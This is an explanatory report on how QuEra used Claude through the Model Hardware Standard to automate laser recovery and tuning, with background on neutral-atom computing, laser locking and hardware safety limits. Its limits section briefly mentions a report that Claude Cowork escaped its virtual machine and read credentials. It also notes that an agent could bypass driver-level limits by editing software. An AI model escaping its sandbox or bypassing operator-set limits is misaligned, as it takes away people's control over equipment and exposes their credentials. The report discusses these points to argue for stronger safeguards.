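# How QuEra used Claude to automate laser recovery and tuning, and what that does for installing quantum computers

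## The August 2026 announcement and the machine it concerns

On 27 August 2026 QuEra (2026), a Boston company that builds quantum computers, announced that Anthropic's AI model Claude had automated the recovery and tuning of a laser system, part of the upkeep of its machines. QuEra's computers store information in single atoms and control those atoms with laser light, and each laser has to stay at a precise frequency. When one drifts too far, the computer stops until a specialist brings the laser back. Claude wrote and tested a program that does this in seconds, where an expert needs five to ten minutes. It also found feedback settings that make the laser quieter and less likely to fail. QuEra said in the announcement's title that the work would speed up "commercial-grade" deployments, because a national laboratory or computing centre with a machine on its own premises would need only a little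 of a laser specialist's time instead of a resident specialist.

Claude worked here as an agent, a language model that takes actions through tools, reads the results and chooses its next action. Its tools were the laser's own instruments, which it reached through the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a specification for letting AI agents read and control physical devices. Anthropic started MHS with HHMI Janelia, a research campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. Anthropic opened a research preview of MHS on the same day as QuEra's announcement and presented QuEra as one of several early partners, so QuEra's news was also a launch example for Anthropic's product. The other laboratories in Anthropic's post worked with biology equipment such as microscopes and liquid handlers. Fortune (2026) covered the standard as Anthropic's first venture into "physical AI". Neither company named the version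 of Claude in its announcement.

QuEra used Claude to automate two jobs, recovery and tuning. A laser is locked when feedback holds it at its required frequency. Recovery, or relocking, means returning a laser that has lost its lock to the correct frequency and checking that it is there, since a laser can also jump to a wrong frequency and stay there stably. Tuning means adjusting the feedback settings of a working lock so that the laser is quieter and loses lock less often. Some of the press coverage called both jobs "tuning". Dexter (2026), in *ИИ научился настраивать квантовый компьютер, и делает это гораздо быстрее человека* on the Russian site iXBT, reported that AI had learned to tune a quantum computer and did it much faster than a person. OODA Loop's *Claude-developed controller fixes quantum computer laser drift in seconds* opens with the difficulty of keeping lasers "precisely tuned",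 but the figures it then gives are not for tuning.

The comparison of seconds with minutes applies to recovery, as do the 695 successes in 700 trials that most outlets repeated. For tuning, QuEra mainly claimed a better lock, though it also claimed gains in speed. According to its technical account, *Holding the Light* (2026), a specialist needs 15 to 30 minutes per tune, and both recovery and tuning now run in seconds, but QuEra reported timed trials only for recovery. Setting up a second wavelength from scratch took one night instead of weeks.

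Claude did both jobs on a testbed, a separate laser setup at QuEra with roughly $700,000 worth of hardware, not on a computer in service. This is easy to miss because QuEra's opening summary refers to the laser system "in a QuEra quantum computer" and Anthropic wrote of lasers inside QuEra's machines. QuEra's technical account is more exact and describes live machines as the next step. Gonzales (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Automate Quantum Computer Laser Controls*, likewise described use on live processors as QuEra's aim. The finished recovery program runs without Claude, but the tuning procedure still needs it.

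### What a neutral-atom quantum computer is

A quantum computer calculates with qubits. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, while a qubit can also be in a superposition, a weighted combination of the two. Qubits can also be entangled, meaning they share a joint state that can't be described by listing the state of each one separately. A program changes these states step by step, which most quantum computers do with gates, operations on one or two qubits at a time. Measuring the qubits at the end gives a 0 or 1 for each.

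In a neutral-atom quantum computer, each qubit is a single uncharged atom, and two of the atom's energy levels serve as 0 and 1. The atom moves between levels by absorbing or emitting light, which it does readily only if the light's frequency matches the energy difference. The lasers therefore have to be tuned to the right frequency. The atoms occur naturally and are all identical, so most of the engineering goes into the light.

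*Aquila* (Wurtz, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes QuEra's 256-qubit machine of the same name. At its centre is a glass vacuum cell about two centimetres in size, with a microscope objective and a camera pointed at it and racks of control electronics around it. The rubidium atoms inside occupy an area less than 200 micrometres wide, about the width of three human hairs. Light of six wavelengths converges on that spot. Experiments with atoms often need several stabilized lasers at different wavelengths for different steps, as UCSB's *New Optica Quantum Publication* (2026) notes.

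### One run, laser by laser

A run begins with a thin rubidium vapour at room temperature, whose atoms move too fast to hold. Lasers slow them down, using light at a frequency slightly below the one a resting atom absorbs. For an atom moving towards the beam, the Doppler effect shifts the light up into resonance, so the atom absorbs photons head-on and loses speed. For an atom moving away, the light shifts further out of resonance and has little effect. Beams from all sides cool the atoms to within millionths of a degree of absolute zero. If the cooling laser drifts above the resonance, the same mechanism heats the atoms, and if it drifts far away in either direction, it does almost nothing. Without a cold cloud there are no atoms to load, so the run ends.

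Another laser then traps the atoms. A spatial light modulator, a device much like the one in a projector, shapes the beam into hundreds of tightly focused spots called optical tweezers, whose light pulls cold atoms towards the brightest point. Each spot catches an atom only about 60% of the time, so Aquila needs some 600 traps to fill 256 places. The trapping laser's frequency is set well away from the atoms' resonance, so an error of a few kilohertz has no noticeable effect. With a much larger error, the atoms can absorb the light and heat up until they escape, or, if the frequency crosses to the other side of the resonance, the force reverses and pushes them out of the focus.

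The machine then arranges the atoms. The camera takes a picture to find which traps hold an atom, and a movable tweezer, steered by sound waves in a crystal, carries atoms from a reservoir at the edges into the gaps. It fills the chosen places with a success rate above 99%. Bad light at this stage causes atoms to be lost on the way, which leaves holes in the pattern. A second picture reveals the holes, and Wurtz and colleagues advise users to discard runs with an incomplete array, so a fault here wastes runs but doesn't make the answer wrong.

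The computation then runs, lasting at most four microseconds for an ordinary cloud user on Aquila, out of a cycle that takes a tenth of a second or more. The traps switch off, and two lasers, at 420 and 1013 nanometres, together lift an atom's outer electron from its ground state (0) to a Rydberg state (1), a highly excited orbital that extends far from the nucleus. Atoms in Rydberg states interact strongly with their neighbours. If one atom of a close pair is already in the Rydberg state, the energy needed to excite the other shifts so far that the lasers can no longer excite it. What happens to one atom therefore depends on the other, which is how the machine entangles them.

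Computers that run gates use the Rydberg state only briefly. They store 0 and 1 in two long-lived lower levels, and a laser pulse carries out a two-qubit gate by taking a pair of atoms to the Rydberg state and back. Physics World's *Neutral-atom quantum computers are having a moment* reports that a team led by Mikhail Lukin of Harvard applied such a gate to 60 qubits with a single laser pulse and got it right 99.5% of the time. Lukin considered sharing the pulse a great advantage of neutral atoms, but it also means that an error in the laser's frequency affects all 60 qubits.

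How large an error can this step bear? Two quantities decide it. The detuning, Δ, is the gap between the frequency of the light and that of the atom. The Rabi frequency, Ω, is the rate at which the light drives the atom between 0 and 1 when the match is exact. From the equations that Wurtz and colleagues give for a single atom, it follows that an atom starting in 0 reaches 1 with a probability of at most

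$$P_{\max} = \frac{\Omega^2}{\Omega^2 + \Delta^2}$$

Aquila's highest Ω is 15.8 radians per microsecond. If one of the two lasers jumps by a gigahertz, Δ is about 6,280 radians per microsecond. The probability of a flip then falls to about six in a million, and the atoms stay at 0. If the laser is only 10 kilohertz off, which is one part in 10¹¹ and about the tolerance that Wurtz and colleagues state, the probability is still almost 1, so a single flip works well. But a timing error builds up while a qubit is in superposition. The qubit behaves like a clock hand read against a dial set by the laser, and a 10-kilohertz offset puts the hand 14 degrees out after four microseconds. A qubit that the program should have returned to 0 would then read 1 in about 1.6% of runs.

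Claude's two jobs correspond to these two kinds of trouble. Recovery deals with a laser that is so far off that nothing works, and tuning deals with the small, constant jitter that makes results slightly wrong. The testbed's laser was one used for this driving step. noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, which summarizes what the partners published, identifies it as the titanium-sapphire laser that manipulates the qubits.

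Small errors accumulate as programs get longer. A logical qubit counters this by encoding one error-protected qubit in many physical qubits, so that the computer can detect and correct faults in some of them. This works only if the physical qubits are already good enough, and Physics World gives an error rate below 1% per gate as the rule of thumb. QuEra states that the lasers driving logical qubits must hold their frequency to within one kilohertz or better, ten times tighter than the figure for Aquila, though it calls the number illustrative. There is independent evidence that steadier lasers reduce errors. The University of Colorado Boulder (2025) reported that a group led by the physicist Jun Ye built an exceptionally stable laser system, tested it on neutral-atom qubits, and reached a lower error rate than anyone had before with that design of qubit.

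The run ends with a photograph. The traps switch on again, recapture the atoms in state 0 and push out those in the Rydberg state. A last laser makes the remaining atoms glow, and the camera records which places are bright (0) and which are empty (1). If this laser is off frequency, the atoms scatter less light, and a dim atom looks like a missing one, which puts a false 1 in the result. Even when every laser works properly, Aquila misreads about 1% of the atoms in the ground state and 8% of those in the Rydberg state. The machine then releases the atoms and starts over with new ones, up to ten times a second. Users typically ask for around a hundred runs of the same program, so the lasers have to stay stable for much longer than the few microseconds of computing.

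Calibration keeps all this in order. QuEra describes it in a job notice, Chicago Quantum Exchange's *Quantum Scientist*, as routines that keep the machine and its subsystems performing to specification. Laser upkeep is one part of calibration, and the pilot covered only part of laser upkeep. The Quantum Insider's *QuEra Uses Anthropic AI Agent to Automate Critical Quantum Computer Process* states that the work does not demonstrate autonomous maintenance of an entire quantum computer.

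### QuEra, Aquila and the customer's site

QuEra came out of research at Harvard and MIT. The encyclopedia article *QuEra Computing* dates the company's founding to 2018 and names Lukin and the physicist Markus Greiner among the founders. In December 2023, a Harvard team under Lukin, working with QuEra, published a demonstration of 48 logical qubits.

The company offers two lines of machine. The first, Aquila, works in what QuEra calls analog mode. A user chooses where the atoms sit and how the strength, phase and detuning of the laser light change over time, and the atoms then evolve continuously under that light while interacting with each other. Aquila does not use gates and cannot run every quantum program, but it suits simulations of other quantum systems and certain optimization problems. The second line, Gemini, is a 260-qubit computer that runs gates.

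Anyone can use Aquila through Amazon Braket, Amazon's cloud quantum computing service. AWS's *QuEra* explains that a customer first specifies the positions of the atoms and then the time course of the drive. When a laser loses its lock, the customer's job waits in a queue while QuEra's staff fix the fault, sometimes at night. Sergio Cantu, the company's vice president of quantum systems, spoke of "people driving at 2 am to fix a laser lock". QuEra had already automated recovery from common disturbances, and it says Aquila's uptime is above 99%. Claude's task was to handle the rarer and more severe failures.

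When a machine is on a customer's premises, the people who know its lasers may be a flight away. QuEra sells such machines, and its laser team looks after sites in the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom, according to its May 2026 job notice, *Laser Systems Engineer* (2026). In another notice, *Laser Systems Engineer (UK)*, the company sought a local laser lead for its computer at Harwell in England, who would be the first to respond to laser faults there and would coordinate with the team in Boston. A program that recovers a lost lock by itself would take over some of that work. But the engineer would also upgrade the lasers, deal with suppliers and support local research, and the pilot covered none of those duties.

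## How a laser is held at one frequency, and how it is lost

The illustrative tolerance of one kilohertz that QuEra gives for its qubit lasers is a minute fraction of the light's own frequency, f = c/λ, where c is the speed of light and λ the wavelength. Light at 800 nanometres, a typical wavelength for a titanium-sapphire laser, therefore oscillates about 375 trillion times a second, and one kilohertz is about 3 parts in 10¹² of that. On a length equal to the Earth's circumference, the same relative error would be a tenth of a millimetre. As a change in wavelength it comes to

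$$\Delta\lambda = \frac{\lambda^2\,\Delta f}{c} = \frac{(800\times10^{-9}\ \text{m})^2 \times 1000\ \text{Hz}}{3\times10^{8}\ \text{m/s}} \approx 2\times10^{-18}\ \text{m}$$

or 2 × 10⁻⁹ nanometres.

No titanium-sapphire laser stays that steady by itself. QuEra says that temperature, vibration and air pressure push its lasers off target all day. Each slightly changes the path of the light inside the laser, which changes the frequency. A feedback loop therefore has to measure and correct the frequency continuously.

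### The feedback loop

The loop needs a standard to compare the laser with, usually a reference cavity made of two highly reflective mirrors that face each other across a fixed gap. Light builds up between the mirrors, and much of it passes through, only if a whole number of half-wavelengths fits into the gap. *A Field-Deployable 2U Ultra-Stable Laser with Sub-Hertz Linewidth* (Jiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-centimetre-long cavity, built for a portable laser, that passes light only within a band 9.5 kilohertz wide.

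When a laser is locked to a cavity, its frequency shifts if the distance between the cavity's mirrors changes. In a cavity 10 centimetres long, a change of 0.3 picometres, less than a hundredth of the width of an atom, shifts the frequency of an 800-nanometre laser by one kilohertz. Builders therefore use a special glass that hardly expands, and keep the cavity in a vacuum. Near room temperature, the glass used by Jiao and colleagues expands by roughly one part in a billion per degree, so a warming of a few thousandths of a degree would shift the frequency by a kilohertz.

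The loop also needs an error signal, a voltage that shows how far the laser is off and in which direction. At the peak, the transmitted light dims whichever way the laser drifts, so its brightness doesn't show the direction. The laser can instead be held partway down one side of the peak, where the light gets brighter in one direction and dimmer in the other. *A simple digital system for tuning and long-term frequency stabilisation* (2014) describes a titanium-sapphire laser that works this way. The most widely used method is Pound-Drever-Hall locking. A modulator adds two weak extra frequencies to the beam, one on each side of the main one. The extra light lies outside the resonance and bounces off the cavity almost unchanged. The main light comes back with a phase shift whose sign depends on whether the laser's frequency is too high or too low. A detector picks up the interference between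 the two, and electronics convert it into a voltage that is zero exactly on resonance.

A controller then calculates the correction. One part is proportional to the current error, another to the error accumulated over time, and often a third to how fast the error is changing. The strength of each part is adjustable, and Claude later tuned settings of this kind.

Finally, actuators apply the correction to the laser. Actuators that move far tend to be slow, so designers combine them with faster ones that move only a little. The titanium-sapphire laser in *A tunable low-drift laser stabilized to an atomic reference* (2016) has three large piezoelectric rings that make big corrections up to a few hundred times a second. A small mirror on a separate, faster piezo corrects rapid jitter, and its first mechanical resonance is above 50 kilohertz.

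Even the fastest actuator acts slightly late, because the signal takes time to travel around the loop. If the delay is half the period of a fluctuation, the error has already reversed by the time the correction arrives, so the correction makes it worse. Yan, Lannig and colleagues (2025), in *A High-Power Clock Laser Spectrally Tailored for High-Fidelity Quantum State Engineering*, put the practical limit for high-performance loops at a few megahertz. They used a glass reference cavity to steady their laser against fast noise, and a silicon one at 124 kelvin, which is more stable over long times, to correct drifts slower than 500 hertz.

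### Inside a titanium-sapphire laser

A titanium-sapphire laser is hard to keep at one frequency because it can run at so many. A green pump laser supplies energy to titanium ions in a sapphire crystal, which then emit light. The thesis *Paraxial fluid of light in hot atomic vapors* (2020) gives the crystal's range as 670 to 990 nanometres in the SolsTiS, a commercial model made by the Scottish company M Squared. Mirrors send the light round a closed ring and back through the crystal. The laser can run only at frequencies for which a whole number of wavelengths fits into one trip round the ring, and these are called its modes. Assuming the trip is half a metre long, which is plausible for a laser head 24 centimetres in length, the modes are 600 megahertz apart. The crystal's range then contains about 240,000 modes, and the laser has to run on only one of them.

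QuEra lists three elements that select and hold this mode. It doesn't name the laser model, but the SolsTiS has the same three.

The birefringent filter coarsely selects the laser's wavelength. It is a crystal plate that changes the light's polarization by an amount that depends on the wavelength, and only light that emerges with the right polarization travels round the ring without loss. A motor turns the plate to change the selected wavelength. The selected band is still wide enough to contain dozens of modes.

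The etalon selects more finely. It has two parallel, partly reflecting surfaces and works like a very short reference cavity, so its transmission peaks at evenly spaced frequencies. *Quantum correlations by four-wave-mixing in atomic vapor* (2011) describes another commercial laser whose etalon is a sheet of glass half a millimetre thick. The birefringent filter selects one of the etalon's peaks, and that peak selects one mode of the ring. Tilting the etalon moves its peaks. The etalon has its own feedback loop, which keeps the selected peak centred on the running mode.

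The piezo makes the fast, smooth adjustments. It is a piece of ceramic that changes length with the voltage across it. One of the ring's mirrors is mounted on it, so changing the voltage changes the length of the ring and shifts the frequency of the running mode. Lengthening the ring by one wavelength, 800 nanometres, shifts every mode by one spacing.

The figures in this table come from M Squared's *SolsTiS Data Sheet* and *SolsTiS User Manual v10.0*. The linewidth is the range of frequencies over which the laser's light spreads.

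| Element | Job | Reach | Linewidth with this element in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birefringent filter | Chooses an etalon peak | 700–1000 nm, in jumps of 0.15–0.7 nm | below 20 GHz |
| Etalon | Chooses a mode of the ring | Within one of those jumps | below 5 MHz |
| Piezo mirror, locked to the laser's own reference cavity | Holds and slides the mode | More than 25 GHz without a break, if the etalon follows | below 50 kHz |

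At 800 nanometres, a jump of 0.15 to 0.7 nanometres equals 70 to 330 gigahertz, well beyond the piezo's 25-gigahertz range. Other makers quote ranges of the same order of magnitude. MKS's *Matisse 2 tunable ring laser*, for example, tunes continuously over 50 gigahertz.

The 50 kilohertz figure in the last row applies over a tenth of a millisecond. Over longer times, the built-in reference cavity drifts. *Paraxial fluid of light in hot atomic vapors* gives the drift as about 50 megahertz per hour for each degree of temperature change. The experiments in that thesis tolerated the drift, with the laser reset by hand from time to time. A laser that drives qubits can't drift that much, so it also needs a much more stable external cavity.

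### Mode hops and wrong-mode locks

A laser can lose its lock without changing modes. If someone blocks the beam to the cavity, the error signal disappears. If a slow drift drives the piezo to the end of its travel, the loop can't correct any further. In both cases the laser usually stays close to the frequency it was locked to.

A mode hop is worse. Suppose the laser is running on mode A, with the etalon's peak centred on it, and someone bumps the table. The mirrors shake, and for a moment the peak lies closer to the neighbouring mode B. Light in B now loses less on each trip round the ring than light in A, so B grows and takes the energy the crystal had been giving to A, until A dies out. The etalon's feedback loop then centres the peak on B, because the laser is now running on B. When the shaking stops, the ring returns to its old length, but the laser stays on B.

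Turning the knobs back to their old positions doesn't help much either. The piezo voltage sets only the length of the ring, and each length permits a series of frequencies. QuEra compares the laser to a ball on a see-saw with dips in it. If the ball has settled in a different dip, levelling the board again doesn't return it to the original one.

The piezo can compensate for a hop to the next mode of the ring if it has enough travel left, since a shift of 600 megahertz is well within its range. A hop to the next peak of the etalon is too large for the piezo, and only a coarser element can undo it.

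After a hop, the laser can also lock again to the wrong resonance of its reference cavity. In a cavity 10 centimetres long, the resonances are 1.5 gigahertz apart (c/2L, where L is the distance between the mirrors). *Fiber Coupled Laser Frequency Shifter* (2017), from the manufacturer Stable Laser Systems, gives the same spacing for a standard stable cavity. At 800 nanometres, 250,000 half-wavelengths fit between the mirrors. If the laser locks one resonance higher, 250,001 fit, and the wavelength is 799.9968 nanometres. The transmitted light is just as bright and the error signal passes through zero just as steeply, so the feedback loop shows no sign of a fault. But the frequency is off by 1.5 million times the permitted kilohertz, much too far for the light to drive the atoms.

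The cavity signal therefore can't confirm a recovery by itself, so the laser must also be checked against an absolute wavelength reference. This is typically a wavemeter, which measures wavelength directly. *A self-injection locked DBR laser for laser cooling of beryllium ions* (2018) says that such readings are precise to a megahertz at best and can drift without recalibration. That is a thousand times too coarse to hold a qubit laser, but easily fine enough to distinguish resonances 1.5 gigahertz apart. The wavemeter therefore identifies the right resonance, and the cavity holds the laser there precisely. Atoms can also serve as an absolute reference. The 2014 titanium-sapphire system corrected the slow drift of its cavity by comparing its laser with a second one locked to rubidium vapour.

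### Bringing the laser back by hand

If the laser has stayed near its target, a specialist can sweep the piezo until light comes through the cavity again and then switch the feedback back on. A laser stuck on a distant mode needs the longer sequence that QuEra calls titanium-sapphire mode-hop recovery:

1. Sweep the coarse element past the threshold. The specialist has to turn it beyond the point where the laser finally leaves the wrong mode, since a smaller movement leaves the laser where it is. On a SolsTiS, turning the birefringent filter changes the wavelength in jumps of one etalon spacing. M Squared recommends a medium speed in its manual, because at higher speeds it is easy to overshoot the wavelength or run into another of the filter's bands.
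2. Ease back quickly. The setting that dislodged the laser is too far over to keep it on the target mode, and continuing the sweep would push it into yet another one.
3. Capture the mode. With the coarse elements in place, the finer ones bring the laser onto the cavity resonance, and the feedback takes hold.
4. Verify. The specialist compares the wavelength with the absolute reference and starts again if the laser has locked to the wrong resonance.

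Most of the difficulty is in the first two steps, because the threshold varies with the positions of the filter and the etalon relative to each other. The laser's condition matters too. According to *Paraxial fluid of light in hot atomic vapors*, the robustness of the SolsTiS's internal lock depends strongly on the pump beam's alignment. A movement that worked last month may therefore fail today, which helps explain why QuEra relied on people who knew its particular lasers well.

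### What automatic relocking could already do

Physicists had automated the easier recoveries years before Claude worked on the problem. The usual method needs only a brightness threshold and a sweep. In a recent example, the laser of Jiao and colleagues, a microcontroller monitors the light that passes through the cavity. When the brightness falls below the threshold, the controller sweeps the piezo until the light returns, and the feedback loop closes again. In about 100 trials, the median recovery took 1.14 seconds, and about 98% took no more than 1.5 seconds. Vibrations sometimes made the brightness jump and triggered an unnecessary relock, so the team made the controller wait half a second before reacting.

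Earlier versions differ mainly in how they sweep and how their builders tested them. *An auto-locking ultra-stable laser with sub-hertz linewidth* (2022) reports a test in which the laser's light was repeatedly switched off and the laser was relocked 157 times. *Compact embedded device for lock-in measurements and experiment active control* (2018) describes an instrument that sweeps back and forth, a little further each time, until it finds the resonance. When its developers hit the optical table hard to test it, the instrument went through three rounds of relocking while the table was still shaking.

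Recovering a laser within seconds is not new and doesn't require AI if the laser stays near its target frequency. But the piezo sweep fails after a large mode hop, because the right frequency is then outside the piezo's range. The controller can also lock the laser to the wrong mode without detecting the error, because it accepts the first resonance that passes a brightness threshold.

Adding a wavemeter deals with part of this. *A low maintenance Sr optical lattice clock* (2016) describes an atomic clock whose auxiliary diode lasers recover from mode hops automatically. If normal feedback fails to recover a laser, the program ramps the piezo while monitoring the wavelength. It then steps the laser's current to move the mode-hop-free tuning range towards the required wavelength. However, a diode laser has fewer elements to coordinate than a titanium-sapphire laser.

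The closest precedent for QuEra's problem is in an appendix to *Mid-circuit measurements on a single species neutral alkali atom quantum processor* (2023). The processor used a SolsTiS laser locked to an external glass cavity, and a conventional program relocked it using three instruments. A light meter behind the cavity showed whether light was getting through. A wavemeter showed whether the laser had moved to another of the cavity's main resonances. A small camera photographed the transmitted beam to show whether it was a single round spot. Light can also resonate in a cavity in other patterns, each at a slightly different frequency, and a lock on one of those is also a wrong-mode lock.

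When the laser lost its lock on the target frequency, the program used the wavemeter to bring the frequency back toward the target. The wavemeter was not accurate enough within half a resonance spacing of the target, so the program then switched to the camera. It changed the laser's frequency slowly until the correct spot appeared, while adding a small, rapid sweep so that each photograph covered a wider range of frequencies. It then stopped the slow change and switched the full feedback back on.

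Each attempt to relock the laser succeeded about 70% of the time, and the program tried again after a failure. Four attempts would restore the lock in 99% of cases if they were independent, but they aren't when the cause of the failure persists. The program switched the feedback back on with its existing settings, and did not adjust the loop's gain or correct an offset in the error signal. Eventually the settings reached their limits, and someone had to reinitialize the system. Still, the laser lost its lock only every few days, and the team kept it in use for weeks at a time.

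By 2023, a conventional program could already recover a titanium-sapphire laser in a neutral-atom processor and catch wrong-mode locks. But it wasn't reliable, and it couldn't deal with settings that had themselves gone wrong. QuEra says its own earlier hand-written script had a similar limit, because it could handle only the failures its authors had thought to list.

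## How Claude was connected to the equipment, and what limited its actions

Claude had to experiment on the laser to find recoveries that nobody had listed. It moved the filter, the etalon or the piezo, read the instruments and tried again. It did this through the Model Hardware Standard, which QuEra began using in spring 2026.

MHS grew out of work on microscopes. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* (2026), an essay on the elmerdata.ai blog, traces it to Alek Kemeny of Anthropic and Arco Bast, a postdoctoral scientist at Janelia. Bast had put the state of a whole microscope rig into one shared table in a computer's memory, where any program could read it. His colleague Virginie Ruetten used to run her microscope by starting seven programs from different vendors in a fixed order. noze reports that adding a camera to her microscope took days before MHS and now takes minutes.

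### The parts of the standard

Laboratory devices are hard to connect because each has its own programming interface. One may accept only Python while another uses Java, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic previews MHS standard for AI agents that operate machines* (2026). At Carnegie Mellon University, an early user of the MHS standard, the robotic arm ran from job files left in a folder, the liquid handler ran from Windows scripts, and the plate reader could be operated only by clicking on a screen, according to noze.

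MHS gives each device a driver, which is software that translates a few general commands into the device's own. The two basic commands are "read", which returns a value such as a temperature, and "write", which sets one. An agent can then use the same commands for the arm and the plate reader. Anthropic claims that this cuts the time needed to connect equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes. Carnegie Mellon's team took about eight hours.

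The driver also makes the device discoverable by announcing it on the network in a standard format. An agent can then find a wavemeter attached to another computer and see which values it provides, without anyone writing a translator for that pair of machines.

To use a laser well, an agent that can turn its birefringent filter also needs to know what turning it does. Usually, that information is in a paper manual or known by an operator. MHS drivers therefore have tags, in which people record such facts in ordinary language. Anthropic gives the example of a robot arm's weight, which matters for moving it safely but may not appear in its code. For QuEra's laser, a useful tag might record that the filter changes the wavelength in jumps and overshoots if it turns too fast. Users can write the tags themselves or let an agent interview them about their setup.

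The driver generates a reference file from the tags, listing what the device can measure, which settings an agent can change, and which safety limits the driver will enforce. Anthropic says this file gives the agent everything it needs to operate the device. That seems too strong, because the file contains only what someone thought to record. QuEra's hand-written recovery script had much the same weakness, but Claude could fill gaps in the file by experimenting.

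An agent can control the devices in three ways:

- **Model Context Protocol (MCP).** The model requests an action in a fixed format, and the software around it carries out the request and returns the result. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* credits the protocol to David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers. Kemeny compared it to USB in an interview with Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI*, because it gives AI models a common plug for software.
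- **Command line.** The agent types text commands, as a person would in a terminal.
- **Code files.** The agent writes a program that calls the drivers, and the program then runs without the model.

None of these depends on Claude. Forlini reports that models from other companies can use MHS too, including open-source ones.

### One command, to the laser and back

Anthropic has not published the format of MHS commands, so this example is a reconstruction from the parts it has described. Suppose the laser's feedback is off and Claude is about to test how the frequency responds to the piezo.

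1. Claude looks up the piezo in the laser's reference file and finds the unit of its voltage and the permitted range.
2. It requests a write with a new voltage. The harness, an ordinary program that runs the model and carries out its requests, passes this to the driver through MCP.
3. The driver compares the voltage with the permitted range. If the value is too high, the driver rejects it and nothing reaches the laser. Otherwise it translates the request into the command that the laser's control box understands.
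4. The voltage changes and the piezo moves its mirror. In the half-metre ring assumed earlier, lengthening the round trip by 80 nanometres lowers the frequency of 800-nanometre light by 60 megahertz.
5. Claude requests two reads, one from the light meter behind the reference cavity and one from the wavemeter. The drivers return two numbers, which the harness adds to the model's input as text.
6. Claude compares the numbers with what it expected and chooses the next action.

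Claude observes the laser only through the same readings a specialist at the bench receives, so it cannot detect a fault that changes none of them.

### Why the model stays out of the fast loop

A model has to generate text before each action, so a cycle like this one takes seconds. That is fast enough for exploring but too slow for recovery, which requires a quick sweep of a coarse element and a quick return, so Claude puts such sequences into code files. Anthropic observed the same pattern when Claude aligned a laser beam. Claude moved the beam, looked at the result through a camera and repeated this until it understood the effect of each adjustment. Then it wrote a script that performed the whole alignment as one command.

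The script was deterministic, meaning the same readings always led to the same action. Engineers can read such a program, test it hundreds of times, and know that the same version will run afterward. SiliconANGLE notes that it also costs less to run than a model.

Even a program is too slow to replace the laser's own feedback electronics. With a delay of τ, corrections arrive half a period late, and so do harm, at the frequency

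$$f = \frac{1}{2\tau}$$

and a practical loop has to work well below it. The delays in this table are illustrative, except that QuEra does describe its feedback as a microsecond loop.

| What acts | Delay | Corrections reverse at | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2 seconds | 0.25 hertz | Runs experiments, writes and revises the program |
| The finished program | 5 milliseconds | 100 hertz | Identifies a fault, moves the coarse elements, restores the feedback |
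| Feedback electronics | 1 microsecond | 500,000 hertz | Hold the frequency |

Vibration and electrical noise disturb a laser thousands of times a second, too fast for anything in the first two rows to correct. QuEra says that Claude's code therefore supervises the feedback loop rather than running inside it. The program can change the loop's settings or switch it back on, but the electronics make each correction. A healthy lock should therefore survive if the program crashes or the connection to the model is lost.

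### Limits outside the model

QuEra let Claude operate the testbed only within limits that people had set. MHS supports three kinds of limits. A bound is a permitted range for a setting, such as a maximum laser power. An interlock blocks an action unless a condition is met. For example, it can prevent a laser from switching on while its enclosure is open. An emergency stop halts the equipment regardless of what any program is doing.

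According to QuEra, MHS enforces all three at the hardware interface, independently of the model. If Claude tries to set a forbidden power, the write should fail whether the value was deliberate or a typing error. The company says the limits also apply to the finished recovery program, which implies that it still sends its commands through MHS. A machine at a customer's site would then need the MHS drivers, but not Claude.

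A case from ordinary computing shows why it matters where such limits are placed. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* mentions an earlier report that Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product, could escape its virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software, and read credentials on a Mac. At QuEra, Claude erred on the side of caution, often pausing for approval, but a laboratory can't count on it doing so every time.

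How hard a limit is to work around depends on where it is implemented. Some limits are in the wiring. Agilent's *Emergency stops* describes a plate-handling robot with a red button that breaks an interlock circuit and disables the motors. Software cannot restart the motors while the circuit is open. Other limits are in the device's own safety controller. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* describes arms that stop themselves if they exceed a safety limit or if someone cuts a wire in the emergency-stop circuit. These protections do not cover the tool at the end of the arm, so the laboratory has to assess it separately.

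Claude can write and run software, so it could bypass a limit that exists only in the MHS driver if its account on the laboratory computer had permission to edit the driver or send commands directly to the laser's control box. A laboratory can prevent this by running the driver under a separate account or on a separate computer, and by keeping the most important limits in the device itself. QuEra hasn't said how it divided these permissions. Its press release says that agents operate within the declared limits "by default", and Strands Agents' *Robots working together*, about Amazon's robotics software, uses the same phrase. Neither document explains who can change the default.

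### Carnegie Mellon's six faults

The most direct public test of these protections comes from Carnegie Mellon, where a team deliberately created six faults before letting the system run:

- a missing plate
- a rotated plate
- a plate reader that was busy
- a disconnected camera
- a device that did not respond
- an active emergency stop

The system blocked all six before any device moved, which matters because an arm that puts a plate into an occupied reader can damage both. Older equipment has some of the same checks. For instance, Agilent's *Software error messages* includes a warning about rotated plates. Carnegie Mellon's system had to combine such information across three computers, so that an arm on one would wait if a reader on another was busy.

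The six successes show that the protection can work, but they give little evidence of how often it would fail. Even if the six had been a random sample of all possible faults, a system that missed 39% of faults would still have blocked all six about one time in 20. The team instead chose the faults, all of which were present before the run began. The test did not include a plate slipping halfway through a transfer, or an agent looking for a way around a block. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* suggests further tests with conflicting commands, outdated device readings and withdrawn permissions.

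Makers of industrial robots have to estimate how often their safety functions will fail dangerously. Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* gives each function a probability of dangerous failure below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or less than one dangerous failure in about 630 years of continuous operation. No equivalent figure exists for MHS. The six blocked runs can't be compared directly with Universal Robots' figure, which covers faults in the safety system itself.

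European law may eventually require an independent assessment. The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and covers safety functions based on AI. TNW argues that an MHS file limiting a robot arm's speed and angles performs a safety function. If so, the maker's own declaration of compliance would no longer be enough for high-risk machinery.

### Protecting the equipment and protecting the experiment

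An agent can keep every device within its limits and still ruin an experiment. It might use up a sample that can't be replaced, or change the conditions for only one of the groups being compared. Even a "read" can do harm if the measurement consumes material or exposes a specimen to light. Carnegie Mellon's agent later discarded a plate and changed the range of concentrations on its own. Its designers had intended it to do this, but a limit on the arm's speed could not have determined whether the plate should be discarded or the concentrations changed.

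Protecting the robot sometimes conflicts with protecting the experiment. Agilent warns that users may be unable to resume a run after an emergency stop.

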